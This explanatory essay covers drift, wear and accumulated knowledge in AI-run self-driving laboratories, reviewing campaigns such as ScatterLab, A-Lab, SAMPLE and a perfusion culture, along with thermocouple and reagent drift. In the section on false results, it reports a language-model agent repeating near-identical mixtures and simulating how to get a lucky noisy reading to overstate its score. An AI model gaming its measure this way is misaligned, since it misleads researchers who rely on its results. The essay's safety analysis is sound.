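# Drift, wear and accumulated knowledge in AI-run laboratories over weeks and months

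## What an AI-run laboratory is and what changes when nobody is there

A self-driving laboratory is one in which software chooses each experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next. Chemists, biologists and materials scientists build such laboratories because the possible recipes for a material or a drug far outnumber what people could test by hand. The idea is about twenty years old. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces it to two robots: Adam, which tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and Eve, which screened drug candidates and used each round's results to pick the next compounds. King reserves the name for laboratories where the automated loop includes both selecting and interpreting experiments, which excludes a robot that works overnight through a fixed list of samples.

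A fixed list of experiments matters for safety because a person has looked at every set of conditions before the robot starts. In a self-driving laboratory, nobody has looked at the conditions of the hundredth experiment by then, because they depend on instrument readings from the previous ninety-nine.

### One cycle, step by step

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately harmless example, in which a commercial laboratory robot mixes food dyes until the mixture absorbs light in the same way as a target sample. Software first picks volumes of red, yellow and blue dye and of water that add up to 250 microlitres. A control layer turns this recipe into robot movements. The robot takes a fresh pipette tip, dispenses the liquids into one well of a 96-well plate and mixes them by drawing the liquid up and pushing it out again. A plate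 reader measures how much light the mixture absorbs at three wavelengths. The software compares the three measurements with the target, adds them to its data and picks the next recipe.

Qin and colleagues ran six campaigns, and nobody intervened in any of them. A campaign is one continuous series of experiments towards a set goal. Each one had 48 cycles and lasted about four hours, and the physical part of a cycle took about four and a half minutes.

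Laboratories that handle hotter or more reactive materials need more checks between choosing an experiment and running it. In *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) describe a layer that checks whether the laboratory can carry out the proposed experiment at that moment. It checks that the instrument is free, the reagents are available, the calibration is still valid and the interlocks permit the experiment. An interlock is a device, separate from the planning software, that blocks or stops a dangerous action. They also point out that the number returned to the software is often an inference, made by a program that fits a curve to a spectrum or a trained model that identifies a crystal phase from a diffraction pattern. The choice of the next experiment then depends on that interpretation as much as on the instrument.

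### Two kinds of decision-maker

The most widely used way to choose the next experiment, according to *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025), is Bayesian optimisation. It has two parts. The first is a surrogate model, a statistical model, fitted to past experiments, that predicts the outcome of untried ones and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Close to conditions that the laboratory has already tested the uncertainty is small, and far from them it is large. The second part is a rule that scores every candidate experiment. A common rule is expected improvement, which Wakabayashi and Otsuka build up from the quantity

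max(0, *f*(*x*) − *y*_best),

where *f*(*x*) is the unknown true outcome at conditions *x* and *y*_best is the best result so far. The software averages this quantity over all the outcomes that the surrogate model considers plausible, and runs the experiment with the highest average.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70 per cent. The model predicts 71 per cent for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 68 per cent for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 10. If the uncertainties follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is about 1.1 points for A and 3.1 for B. The software tests B, despite its lower predicted yield, because B might be much better. The basic calculation assumes that *f* does not change, so it treats a measurement from the first day of a campaign as evidence about the equipment on the thirtieth.

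The other kind of decision-maker is an agent, a language model that plans, calls tools and instruments, and acts on the results over many steps. According to *AutoLabs*, Coscientist, an early system built on GPT-4, broke a synthesis goal into steps, looked up the hardware documentation and sent commands to liquid handlers and remote laboratories. More recently, Smith and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory for six rounds of experiments on protein synthesis. In *La Agente Óptima*, Müller, Bai and colleagues (2026) cite this case as evidence that an agent can keep a campaign going over several rounds.

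Qin and colleagues gave the dye task to both an AI agent and Bayesian optimisation. The agent, Claude Opus 5, worked through each campaign in a single running conversation that held every earlier mixture and result, and it could write and run Python code. It matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 for the first two and did not match the third within 48. One campaign per method and target is thin evidence that the agent is better, and Qin and colleagues say that a more confident conclusion may need further experiments.

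Many systems combine a numerical optimiser with a language-model agent. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the language model as a high-level controller that proposes plans, while conventional programs check the constraints, query the database and run the instruments. In this design the optimiser can still pick temperatures and volumes, and the agent handles documentation, faults and requests from people. The optimiser stores the system's history as a table of numbers and a fitted model, while the agent stores it as a conversation and often as notes in plain language.

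### What a person in the room supplies

Unattended operation means running with nobody present who could notice a fault and act on it. Published claims of "no human intervention" often leave out restocking and maintenance, as Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*. The dye robot, for example, used a new tip for every mixture from a rack of 96, so at its pace somebody would have to refill the rack after about eight hours. That person can also smell solvent, hear a pump straining, or see a drip under a fitting or a solution that has turned brown, and can stop the run before anyone knows the cause.

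*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework from researchers at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and other Chinese institutions, starts from the same observation. Conventional laboratory safety relies on a chemist who recognises the first signs of a runaway reaction (one that heats itself faster than the equipment can cool it), a biologist who spots contamination, or a materials scientist who can tell when a machine is about to fail. Once software makes the decisions, engineers have to design the system to detect these problems, and they can only do that for problems they have thought of.

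*PREVENT* (2025), a study of mobile robot chemists, explains that the robots' laser scanners and force sensors do not detect small hazards such as a vial on the floor, a contaminated glove or a spill. A robot can also drop a vial, or grasp a rack with a misplaced vial in it, without any signal that something went wrong. If nobody intervenes, these events can lead to toxic exposure, fire or explosion, and the robots' lithium-ion batteries can make a fire worse.

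Even in the harmless dye task, the two decision-makers arrived at mixtures for one target whose colours a person could tell apart at a glance. The plate reader gave similar values for both because it measured at only three wavelengths, and the difference fell almost entirely between them. This was not an error, since nobody had asked for the same visible colour. But it shows how little information about a sample reaches the software, which can miss an unexpected colour that chemists have long treated as a warning.

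Engineers have replaced some of this attention with equipment. Enclosures and interlocks reduce exposure to hazardous substances, although *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) cautions that conventional automation still depends on human set-up, supervision and frequent intervention. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses colour, depth and infrared cameras around a laboratory to look for fires, missing protective equipment and people who may have had an accident. These cameras can work all night, but they cannot detect a smell or a change in the sound of a pump, and they cover only what they point at.

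### Drift, degradation and accumulated knowledge

Laboratory equipment is nearly the same at the end of a four-hour run as at the start, but it changes over a longer campaign. In a list of emerging challenges, *Safe-SDL* says that autonomous operation over weeks or months brings problems of "drift, degradation, and accumulated knowledge that current frameworks do not fully address". It gives these problems one sentence and does not analyze them. The admission is still notable because the framework is one of the more complete proposals in the field, with safety limits in mathematical form and a simulated test of each command before the hardware moves.

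Drift is a gradual change in what an instrument reads or delivers while its settings stay the same. In a chamber for growing thin films, the software typically records either the set temperature or the reading of a thermocouple, a temperature sensor near the sample. The sample's surface can be substantially hotter or colder, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that the relation between the recorded and surface temperatures can shift with calibration drift and the chamber's history. The log then shows the same temperature for two films that grew at different temperatures.

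Degradation is loss of function in a part or material through wear, fouling, corrosion or ageing. For example, a dispensing line that handles gels can clog a little more with each sample until it delivers too little and eventually nothing. Degradation often causes drift, and in this case the delivered volume drifts down while the setting stays the same. The two need different responses because recalibration can correct a shifted reading but does not unclog a line.

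Accumulated knowledge is everything the system has learned in operation and acts on: data, fitted models, notes, stored procedures and learned limits. In one dye campaign, the agent wrote notes on its model and plan to a text file and continued from there. Canty and colleagues count the ability to accumulate knowledge among the main attractions of self-driving laboratories. They also point to a weakness in such knowledge, since they expect digital twins, simulations of the laboratory that stand in for slow measurements, to "slowly fall out of touch with reality". *Safe-SDL* relies on a digital twin for its simulated test. It provides for continuously updating the twin from the sensors and for a diagnosis when prediction and observation diverge, which helps as long as the sensors work properly.

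The three processes affect one another. Suppose that a furnace heater ages over a month, until the power that once brought a sample to 600 °C brings it only to 585 °C. This drift makes the first week's results out of date, and predictions based on them are now wrong at every setting. The software may respond to underheated samples by raising the power, which wears the heater further. The way optimisers search can add to the problem. Late in the dye campaigns, both decision-makers kept returning to a narrow range of mixtures, which is sensible over four hours. Over two months, the same search pattern would leave the laboratory with fresh data about one small region and only old data about the rest, including any region the software might suddenly turn to.

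### Physical danger and false results

Two kinds of harm can follow. The first is physical: injury, fire, toxic release or damaged equipment. In *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), Leong and colleagues compare these laboratories with self-driving cars and argue that safety has to move to the forefront of the research as the machines take on a wider range of chemistry. They describe possible accidents ranging from near-misses to catastrophic failures. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of technology and policy, notes that the small amounts of reagent in most such laboratories limit the scale of an accident, except in biology, where an escaped organism can multiply.

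The other harm is a wrong scientific result, which can happen without any accident. When the dye agent concluded that only measurement noise separated its results from the target, it began to repeat nearly identical mixtures in the hope of a lucky reading. In one campaign it even ran simulations to work out how best to get one. A best score found this way overstates how good the recipe is. Record-keeping errors do similar damage. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn against storing a failed measurement in the same way as a failed synthesis, because a failed synthesis is evidence about the recipe, whereas a failed measurement may mean only that the measurement should be repeated. Software that confuses them can abandon a good region of recipes.

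A false result becomes a physical danger when a later experiment relies on it. *Safe-SDL* retells a case in which an automated synthesis made the intended product along with an unexpected by-product of the same mass. The mass spectrometer distinguishes molecules by their mass-to-charge ratio, and at first it did not detect the difference. The system treated the step as a success, ran the next reactions and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second analysis, nuclear magnetic resonance, which depends on a molecule's structure and so can distinguish two substances of equal mass.

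Nobody was hurt, and *Safe-SDL* classes the case as mainly a scientific failure, but the same kind of error could easily be dangerous. Each further step applies heat or adds a reagent on the assumption that the flask contains a known substance, and any safety check on that step depends on the same assumption. If the by-product had reacted violently with the next reagent, the check would have passed a dangerous instruction. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* similarly warns that an agent that relies on a poor predictive model may waste hours of robot time or trigger hazardous conditions.

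It is unknown how often a wrong belief about a material leads to a hazardous action. *Safe-SDL* lists kinds of incident from working laboratories, including overheating under conditions that an AI system recommended, robot collisions, and misidentified materials that led to incompatible mixtures. The last of these shows that it has happened, but the paper gives no dates, places or counts, so we can't tell from it how often this happens or how long the laboratory had been running.

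## What the longest runs on record report

A claim that a laboratory ran for a month can mean that nobody touched it for a month, that somebody refilled it every other morning, or that the machine is estimated to be able to run that long with a larger bottle of reagent. The difference matters for drift and wear, because a person who comes in to change a bottle may also notice a leak.

### Four lifetimes for one machine

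To distinguish these claims, Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, ask researchers to report four figures for operational lifetime, the total time a platform can conduct experiments. Demonstrated lifetime is how long the platform ran, and theoretical lifetime is how long it could have run without the limits of the study. Each is reported both without human help (unassisted) and with it (assisted).

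Their own example is a reactor that grows nanoparticles layer by layer inside tiny droplets. One ingredient went bad within two days, so somebody had to prepare a fresh batch every two days. With those fresh batches, the reactor could run for a month without stopping or being cleaned. Its demonstrated unassisted lifetime is therefore two days, and its demonstrated assisted lifetime is up to a month, about 15 times longer. A more reliable robot would not have extended the unassisted lifetime, because the chemical's shelf life set the limit.

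Most microfluidic reactors, which run reactions in very narrow channels, have demonstrated lifetimes of hours, but Volk and Abolhasani write that many have a theoretical lifetime that is more or less indefinite if the supply of chemicals is not a limit. They also name reasons a real reactor might stop sooner, including fouling and ingredients that degrade. A theoretical lifetime will be too long if it leaves out a process that would stop the reactor earlier, and slow processes are easy to leave out because a run of a few hours rarely reveals them.

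The dye-mixing robot has run unassisted for four hours and could in theory run for about eight before using up its rack of pipette tips. If someone changed the racks, it could in theory continue until the pipette or the plate reader became inaccurate, but we can't tell when that would be from four-hour campaigns.

Volk and Abolhasani consider the average lifetime across trials more important than the maximum, which is sensible because a laboratory whose best run lasted a month may have had to abandon most of its other runs in the first week. They also surveyed 17 published systems and found that 71 per cent reported no data on precision, the spread of results when a laboratory repeats the same experiment. They recommend running a random experiment before each repeat, because back-to-back repeats take place in unusually steady conditions. Spreading these repeats over a whole campaign would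 also show whether the results were drifting.

### Four days at a synchrotron

One of the most candid accounts of what goes wrong comes from a short campaign. *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns* (Anker, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) describes ScatterLab, a modular robot that costs about €2,750 and makes gold nanoparticles. The team took it to MAX IV, a Swedish synchrotron (a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays), for four days of X-ray time. The software tried to make particles whose X-ray scattering matched a computed target. It chose 11 settings for each experiment: the amounts of six liquids, the speed of adding the gold solution, the mixing speed and the brightness of three lamps.

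The campaign produced 56 experiments. The software picked the first 24 at random, then targeted particles of about 5 nanometres in the next 23 and 10 nanometres in the last nine. A full cycle took 17 minutes on average, so 56 cycles would take about 16 hours, but the visit lasted four days. Installing the robot, failed experiments and stoppages must account for at least part of the difference.

Five people monitored the system during the visit, using live plots and a camera feed from each module. Sometimes a pump did not respond because of a queue error or a brief loss of WiFi. At other times, bubbles got into the glass tube where the X-rays hit the sample, or the sample was out of line with the beam. Most errors paused the system until somebody restarted it from the last successful step. When an error spoiled a measurement, the operators had ten seconds to mark the experiment as failed,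 which kept the result out of the optimiser's data. To run without an operator watching, the system would need its own way to detect bubbles.

Two of the faults lasted longer. The mixing module failed after experiment 26, and deposits gradually built up on the quartz cell where the lamps shone on the mixture. The deposits are an example of degradation causing drift, since a dirty cell lets less light through at the same lamp setting. The team had kept the gold solution dilute to prevent a similar problem, metal plating onto the internal parts, but deposits still appeared in less than a week.

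Anker and colleagues acknowledge that these faults may have caused the experimental conditions to drift. The timing of the mixer fault matters because the optimiser's first model came from the 24 random experiments, all done while the mixer still worked. If the mixer was still not working during any later experiments, the software was choosing a mixing speed that had no effect. However, the team repeated some recipes and obtained consistent scattering patterns, which suggests that the drift between those repeats was small. They also report that the workflow ran smoothly under ordinary laboratory conditions, so faults may have been more frequent than usual during the synchrotron visit.

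### Three weeks of cell culture

*Self‐Driving Development of Perfusion Processes for Monoclonal Antibody Production* (Gadiyar, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer campaign, a 27-day cell culture at the drug company Merck. A software agent operated the culture for 20 of those days. The agent was an optimiser that used a statistical model of the culture and no language model. In a perfusion process, fresh nutrient solution flows into the vessel continuously while used solution leaves through a membrane that holds back the cells. The equipment could hold 24 small bioreactors, and the agent worked toward a target in five of them.

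Once a day, an analyser measured the cells and the chemicals around them. The software then refitted its model, predicted the next three days, and chose new settings, such as the temperature, stirring speed and nutrient flow. Twenty days at this pace allow only about 20 decisions per bioreactor. The dye robot made that many in less than two hours. A long campaign can therefore put weeks of wear on the equipment but reveal little about how the software behaves over hundreds of decisions.

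People were also closely involved. The company's research rules required a person to validate changes in settings. Operators looked after the liquid containers and handled the samples, and experts had to deal with any malfunction in the bioreactors or liquid handlers. Gadiyar and colleagues describe these malfunctions only in general terms and don't list or count them. They also don't report how well the acidity and oxygen probes held their calibration over the 27 days, which would have been useful because a changed reading in a living culture may come from the cells or from the probe.

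On day 13 the team injected ammonium into a bioreactor to test the software's response. When the concentration rose above 7 millimolar, the software increased the flow of pyruvate, a nutrient it had learned would lower ammonium. This was the right response to a real disturbance. But if the analyser had drifted upwards, the software would have responded the same way in a healthy culture, because the analyser was its only source of information about the ammonium level.

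One bioreactor run nonetheless provides a strong case for letting a model learn during a run. The software was supposed to keep at least 98 per cent of the cells alive, but the cell line was new to its model. Its chosen temperatures swung widely until day 14, and survival improved only after day 15, when the model had learned from the first half of the run. Freezing the model at the start would have protected it from bad new data but also prevented it from learning about these cells.

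### Berkeley's A-Lab and its night alerts

The best-known claim of continuous operation concerns the A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run together. Its robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and examine the products with X-ray diffraction. According to Gadiyar and colleagues' summary of the original 2023 paper, the laboratory made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days of continuous operation.

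Those numbers of compounds are from before *Nature* corrected the paper. According to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026), the journal made the correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims. The correction was in the news in January 2026, more than two years after the paper was published. The questions Sisson describes were not about worn equipment, but the episode is relevant to long campaigns because a laboratory that learns from its own conclusions can build on a mistaken one for a long time before an outsider checks it.

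Sisson also reports that when a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container of starting material stops the work at night, the robots can't always reset themselves. A sleeping graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. In Volk and Abolhasani's terms, a night with such a repair counts towards the assisted lifetime, even though nobody entered the building. We can't tell from the phrase "17 days of continuous operation" how long the laboratory went between repairs.

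Stopping and calling for help is a good response to a jam but is less useful against drift. If a furnace runs 15 degrees too cool, nothing jams, and the robots carry on with the next sample.

The other famous multi-day run was by a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool, which moved between ordinary laboratory instruments, searching for catalysts that use light to make hydrogen from water. Burger and colleagues reported in 2020 that it had operated autonomously for eight days and performed 688 experiments. Eight days is long for this field, though far short of a month.

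### Campaigns measured in rounds and operations

For several well-known systems, the published measure is an amount of work, so readers must calculate how long the runs took. SAMPLE, for example, designs and tests enzymes that tolerate heat. Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024), in *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, ran four separate copies of its software, each for 20 rounds of three designs. A round took 9 hours on the team's own equipment, but 10 hours split over two days on the commercial cloud laboratory where they ran the campaign. At the cloud laboratory's pace, 20 rounds take at least 40 days but only 200 hours of machine time.

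A cloud laboratory is one that customers operate remotely by submitting code. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* explains that technicians there still do the tasks that are too difficult or not worth the effort to automate, working as much like robots as possible. Customers also find it hard to inspect how the laboratory handled their samples or to trace the cause of a failure. A campaign can therefore run without any intervention by the scientists who own it while technicians keep the equipment working. GPT-5 ran six rounds on the cloud laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks in 2026, but we can't infer from this how long the machines went without attention, because the number of rounds reflects only how often the model chose experiments.

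SAMPLE is more informative about errors. About 9 per cent of its experiments failed, presumably because of mistakes in handling liquids. The system checked whether it had assembled the gene, whether the enzyme's activity followed the expected curve, and whether the activity stood out from the background. An experiment that failed a check went back into the queue. But two faulty results passed all the checks, and the software recorded a heat tolerance for inactive enzymes.

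Rapp and colleagues left the two errors in place to see whether the software would recover. It did, and all four copies ended up in the same region of possible designs. One of the two copies with an error was the fastest of the four to find heat-tolerant enzymes, by round 7, two rounds after its error. The other needed 17 rounds. This is encouraging, but both errors were isolated. A sensor that has drifted makes similar errors in every later measurement, so new data would not correct the old in the same way.

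AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is among the most recent examples. Several AI agents divide up planning the experiment, writing code for the machines and analysing the results, and they coordinate more than 20 kinds of instrument. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the system used 11,382 instrument operations to store digital data in DNA and read it back without errors. People still restock the reagents and maintain the equipment. Completing thousands of operations in a working sequence is impressive evidence of coordination but weaker evidence about ageing, because a fast laboratory could get through them before anything had time to wear.

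Adam, a yeast-testing robot, is the oldest system in this group and had the simplest planned division of labour. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, write that people were supposed only to supply it with yeast strains and consumables. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, and a typical one lasted four days, so at full capacity it would have had about 4,000 under way at once. An incubator fault could affect many of them before the first results came in.

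The article doesn't give the length of a campaign or the number of faults. It does report that Adam's software could cope with noisy readings, gaps and some contamination, but that people were better at noticing flawed plastic plates, faulty instruments and plates in the wrong position. Sparkes and colleagues suggested automatic calibration and fault checks before each run, and expected better hardware to reduce the problem. Checks before a run would miss an instrument that began to drift during it.

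The table brings these reports together. "Length" is calendar time unless it says otherwise.

| System | Length | Amount of work | What people did | Faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droplet reactor | 2 days unassisted, up to a month assisted | 700 samples unassisted | Made a fresh ingredient every two days | Ingredient degraded within two days |
| ScatterLab | 4 days | 56 experiments | Monitored, restarted | Pumps, bubbles, failed mixer, deposits |
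| Perfusion culture | 27 days, 20 under software | About one decision a day in each of five bioreactors | Validated settings, handled liquids and samples, dealt with malfunctions | No list or count |
| A-Lab | 17 days (2023 run) | 58 targets, before the correction | Repairs, some of them remote (2026 account) | Jams, spills, empty containers |
| SAMPLE | At least 40 days at the cloud laboratory's pace | 20 rounds of three designs, four times over | Cloud laboratories use technicians for some tasks | About 9% of experiments failed, two false results accepted |
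| AutoDNA | Not in 中村's account | 11,382 instrument operations | Restocked, maintained | None described |
| Adam | No campaign length | Up to 1,000 new experiments a day | Supplied strains and consumables | Types of fault, no count |

### Months of operation, days without help

None of these campaigns demonstrates months of unattended operation. The droplet reactor and the perfusion culture come closest to a month, and both needed regular help. The clearest figure for time without any help is the droplet reactor's two days. The robot in Burger and colleagues' eight-day run may have worked unaided for longer, depending on what people did for it in that time.

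Runs last months or years only if we count from the day the laboratory opened. The A-Lab has been running for three years, but people refine its machines and respond to its alerts. Even laboratories that advertise that they work without people have published modest tests. *China opens first unmanned AI-driven laboratory in Shanghai* (Lin, July 2026) reports on a laboratory that could supposedly do research without human operators, and whose public demonstration was a five-day validation trial.

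Longer unattended runs may well exist, particularly in companies, which have little reason to publish their maintenance records. But anyone who claims that laboratories already routinely run for months without people should be able to name such a run and say when somebody last touched the equipment.

This gap also affects what we can learn from the long runs that do exist, because each visit may change the state of the equipment. A technician who clears a jam might also straighten a rack or wipe a sensor, and unless somebody writes this down, any resulting sudden shift in the data will be unexplained. If a run with regular visits produces good results for a month, we learn that the equipment worked well with human upkeep, but not how it would have performed without it.

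Volk and Abolhasani's four figures are a clear improvement on a single number, but they don't distinguish between very different kinds of help. A run counts as "assisted" whether someone brings a fresh bottle every two days or a team of five watches the screens. For safety, it would be more useful to know how often people intervened, why, and the longest time between interventions.

### Accidents

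Neither Anker and colleagues nor Gadiyar and colleagues report an injury, a fire or a toxic release, and Sparkes and colleagues mention none in their account of Adam. *Safe-SDL* lists overheating incidents but doesn't give enough detail to show whether drift played a part. These sources therefore contain no confirmed case of drift in an AI-run laboratory causing physical harm.

This is weak evidence of safety, partly because the record is so short. The droplet reactor's month, the perfusion culture, the A-Lab's 17 days and ScatterLab's visit add up to about 78 days. If accidents occur at random at a constant rate of *r* per day, the chance of seeing none in 78 days is e^(−78*r*), which falls below 5 per cent only when *r* exceeds about 0.038. Even if no accident happened in any of these runs, the record would therefore be compatible with about one accident every 26 days.

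The assumption of a constant rate is also optimistic. Worn parts fail more often as they age, so 78 days spread over four laboratories are weaker evidence about the hundredth day of a single campaign than the calculation suggests.

ScatterLab used safe chemicals at room temperature, partly because of the synchrotron's rules, and the perfusion culture consisted of cells in warm nutrient solution. With materials like these, drift will usually spoil a result long before it hurts anyone. These laboratories' safety record doesn't apply to a laboratory that heats flammable solvents, where the same percentage error in temperature or flow could have much worse consequences.

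Finally, people may have prevented accidents without recording them. A student who stops a run because something looks wrong leaves a failed experiment and perhaps a log entry, but no accident report. If an accident did happen, drift would be easy to miss as the cause. When a sensor reads too low and a vessel overheats, the stored data show a normal temperature until the failure, so an investigator who trusts the data will look for another cause.

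## How instrument drift moves a safe limit

A temperature limit in an automated laboratory is usually a number, such as 150 °C, that a program compares with a sensor reading. If the sensor starts to read 5 °C too low, the program will let the vessel reach 155 °C, so the physical limit has moved even though the number is the same. How long a laboratory can run before this becomes dangerous depends on how fast the sensor drifts, what form the drift takes, and how much room the laboratory left below the limit.

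### The forms of drift

In the equations below, *x* is the true value and *m* is what the instrument reads.

| Form | Equation | Behaviour of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | *m* = *x* + *b* | The same at every value of *x*. It can grow steadily, as *b* = *b*₀ + *rt* |
| Gain | *m* = (1 + *g*)*x* | Proportional to *x* |
| Random walk | *b*ₙ₊₁ = *b*ₙ + *ε*ₙ, with random *ε*ₙ | Wanders in both directions, with a typical size that grows as √*n* |
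| Sudden step | *b* jumps by *s* at one moment | Stays at the new level until somebody corrects it |

A pH electrode can have an offset error and a gain error at once. At 25 °C its voltage changes by about 59 millivolts per pH unit, and the instrument converts the voltage into a pH value using a stored offset and slope. If the voltage of the reference electrode, which should stay constant, shifts by 6 millivolts as its filling solution becomes contaminated, every reading is wrong by about 0.1. If instead the slope falls by 5 per cent and the electrode still reads correctly at pH 7, a solution of pH 4 will read 4.15, and a check at pH 7 alone will not detect the error.

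The difference between steady drift and a random walk matters more as a campaign gets longer. A sensor whose reading drifts down by 0.1 °C every day reads 10 °C too low after 100 days. If its error instead moves up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C a day, the standard deviation of the error after 100 days is 1 °C.

*Mirror Furnace for Synchrotron Dark Field X-ray Microscopy Experiments* (2019) describes a step change. The researchers heated a thermocouple with lamps at 37 watts, raised the power to 69 watts, and then returned to 37. The thermocouple read higher than it had the first time because the hotter run had blackened it, making it absorb more light. It may well have been measuring its own temperature correctly, but the relation between its temperature and that of a sample beside it had changed. A calibration on a bench, away from the lamps, might therefore have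 found no fault.

### How fast thermocouples drift

A thermocouple consists of two wires of different alloys joined at the tip, and it produces a voltage that depends on the temperature difference between the tip and the other end. Heat also alters the alloys, which changes the voltage they produce at a given temperature difference. According to the University of Cambridge's *Type K Thermocouple*, oxidation draws chromium out of one of the wires in the common type K, which lowers that wire's contribution to the voltage. Between 200 and 600 °C, the atoms in the same wire also settle into a more ordered arrangement, which raises its contribution. The reading can therefore drift up or down. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, reports type K drift of more than 5 °C between 300 and 500 °C.

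The best measured rates come from metrology. Tucker, Edler and colleagues (2022), in *Thermoelectric stability of dual-wall and conventional type K and N thermocouples*, report tests at six national measurement institutes. Type N thermocouples use an alloy pair designed to be more stable than type K. At the three institutes that held thermocouples at 1200 °C, the readings of conventional type N thermocouples fell by an average of 2.7 °C over 500 hours, or about 0.9 °C a week. The readings of a version with a second protective wall inside the sheath fell by 0.9 °C over the whole period. Individual sensors varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.3 °C among the conventional ones, and one double-walled sensor drifted upwards by about 1 °C.

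Drift is usually slower at lower temperatures. An error estimate in *Design and measurement methods for a lithium vapor box similarity experiment* (2018) allows 0.2 °C for irreversible change in a type N thermocouple after 100 hours at 650 °C, or roughly 0.3 °C a week if the change continues at that rate. The manufacturing tolerance at the same temperature is 2.6 °C, so for the first few weeks it may be a larger source of uncertainty than drift.

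Moving a used thermocouple can cause a much larger error than weeks of drift. The voltage arises along the stretches of wire where the temperature changes, and months at high temperature damage some stretches more than others. If somebody pulls the sensor out slightly, a damaged stretch may move to where the temperature changes most steeply. Morgan and Bentley (1986), in *Ni-based thermocouples in the mineral-insulated metal-sheathed format*, found drifts of up to 10 °C in 200 hours. When they then reduced the immersion depth, the reading dropped by 80 °C.

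The same effect appeared when Germany's measurement institute moved its thermocouples from the test furnace to a calibration furnace. Tucker and colleagues report that the thermocouples read between 57 and 85 °C lower than before the test, because the most damaged wire now lay in the steepest temperature gradient. A laboratory that applied this correction after returning the sensor to its old position would introduce a large error into a sensor that had drifted by only a few degrees. Webster, in *Base-metal thermocouple tolerances and their utility in real-world measurements*, says that traditional calibration of such sensors can be futile, and recommends heat treatments that make the wires more stable and the calibration meaningful. In an unattended laboratory, a technician who knocks a thermocouple while clearing a jam could suddenly shift its reading by more than a year of ordinary drift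 would.

### Detectors, dispensers and alignment

A detector's readings can change through both steady drift and sudden steps. *Forward Beam Monitor for the KATRIN experiment* (2021) describes a detector that counts electrons from radioactive tritium in an experiment to measure the mass of the neutrino. Its count rate rose by about 0.02 per cent an hour over a whole campaign, but by less than 0.01 per cent an hour within single uninterrupted stretches, so much of the rise must have come from events between those stretches. The researchers suspect rising noise and damage to the detector chip.

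They considered this drift acceptable because the monitor compares readings taken seconds to a few hours apart and needs to detect changes of 0.1 per cent. At 0.02 per cent an hour, drift alone takes five hours to reach that size. Over a week it would reach 3.4 per cent. An optical plate reader with a similar drift would work well for comparing samples within an afternoon, but a self-driving laboratory that used it to compare this week's best sample with one from last month could choose the worse one.

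Pumps and pipettes mostly drift in gain, because a worn seal or a partial clog removes a fraction of what they should deliver. *Maintaining and Validating Robotic Screening Systems*, a Technology Networks trade article that gives no drift rates, warns that a liquid handler can pass a general calibration check and still perform poorly with a liquid of a different viscosity. In *Navigating the path to autonomy*, Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (2026) describe a self-driving laboratory they built at Argonne National Laboratory to test battery solvents. They had to change the pipetting flow rates by a factor of about ten to dispense sticky ionic liquids accurately. Calibrating such a machine with water would therefore be a poor test of whether it was still delivering the right dose of an ionic liquid.

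Unlike most sensor errors, an alignment error may have no effect until it passes a threshold. At Argonne, a misaligned pipetting robot picked up an entire 384-well plate of samples when it went to collect more liquid. The plate's narrow wells left little room for error. Robertson and colleagues don't say whether the alignment had shifted in use or had been wrong from the start. But a robot that is slowly losing its position can complete hundreds of transfers without a fault and then lift, drop or crush something.

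Some instruments can measure their own position drift as they work. *Autonomous Investigations over WS2 and Au{111} with Scanning Probe Microscopy* (Thomas, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) describes a microscope that moves a sharp tip over individual atoms. After every ten measurements, the software takes a new image, works out how far the visible features have moved, and shifts its working window by the same amount. In two experiments the drift was about 0.5 and 1.1 ångströms (0.05 and 0.11 nanometres). The microscope operated below 6 kelvin, partly to keep drift this small. The method works because the surface provides a fixed reference for position. A sealed reactor seldom has a fixed reference for temperature.

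### Reagents that change in the bottle

An experiment can drift even when every sensor in the laboratory is accurate, because the ingredients can change. The software records that it added 1 millilitre of a solution, and the pump did deliver that volume, but the solution's composition no longer matches its label.

Evaporation makes solutions stronger. If a fraction *f* of the volume evaporates and only solvent leaves, the concentration rises from *c*₀ to *c*₀/(1 − *f*). A solution that has lost a tenth of its volume is 11 per cent too concentrated. Chemical decay makes reagents weaker, and their concentration often falls as *c*₀e^(−*kt*). A reagent with a half-life of ten weeks loses about 7 per cent of its strength in the first week and half of it by the tenth. The ingredient in Volk and Abolhasani's droplet reactor is an extreme case, as it went bad within two days.

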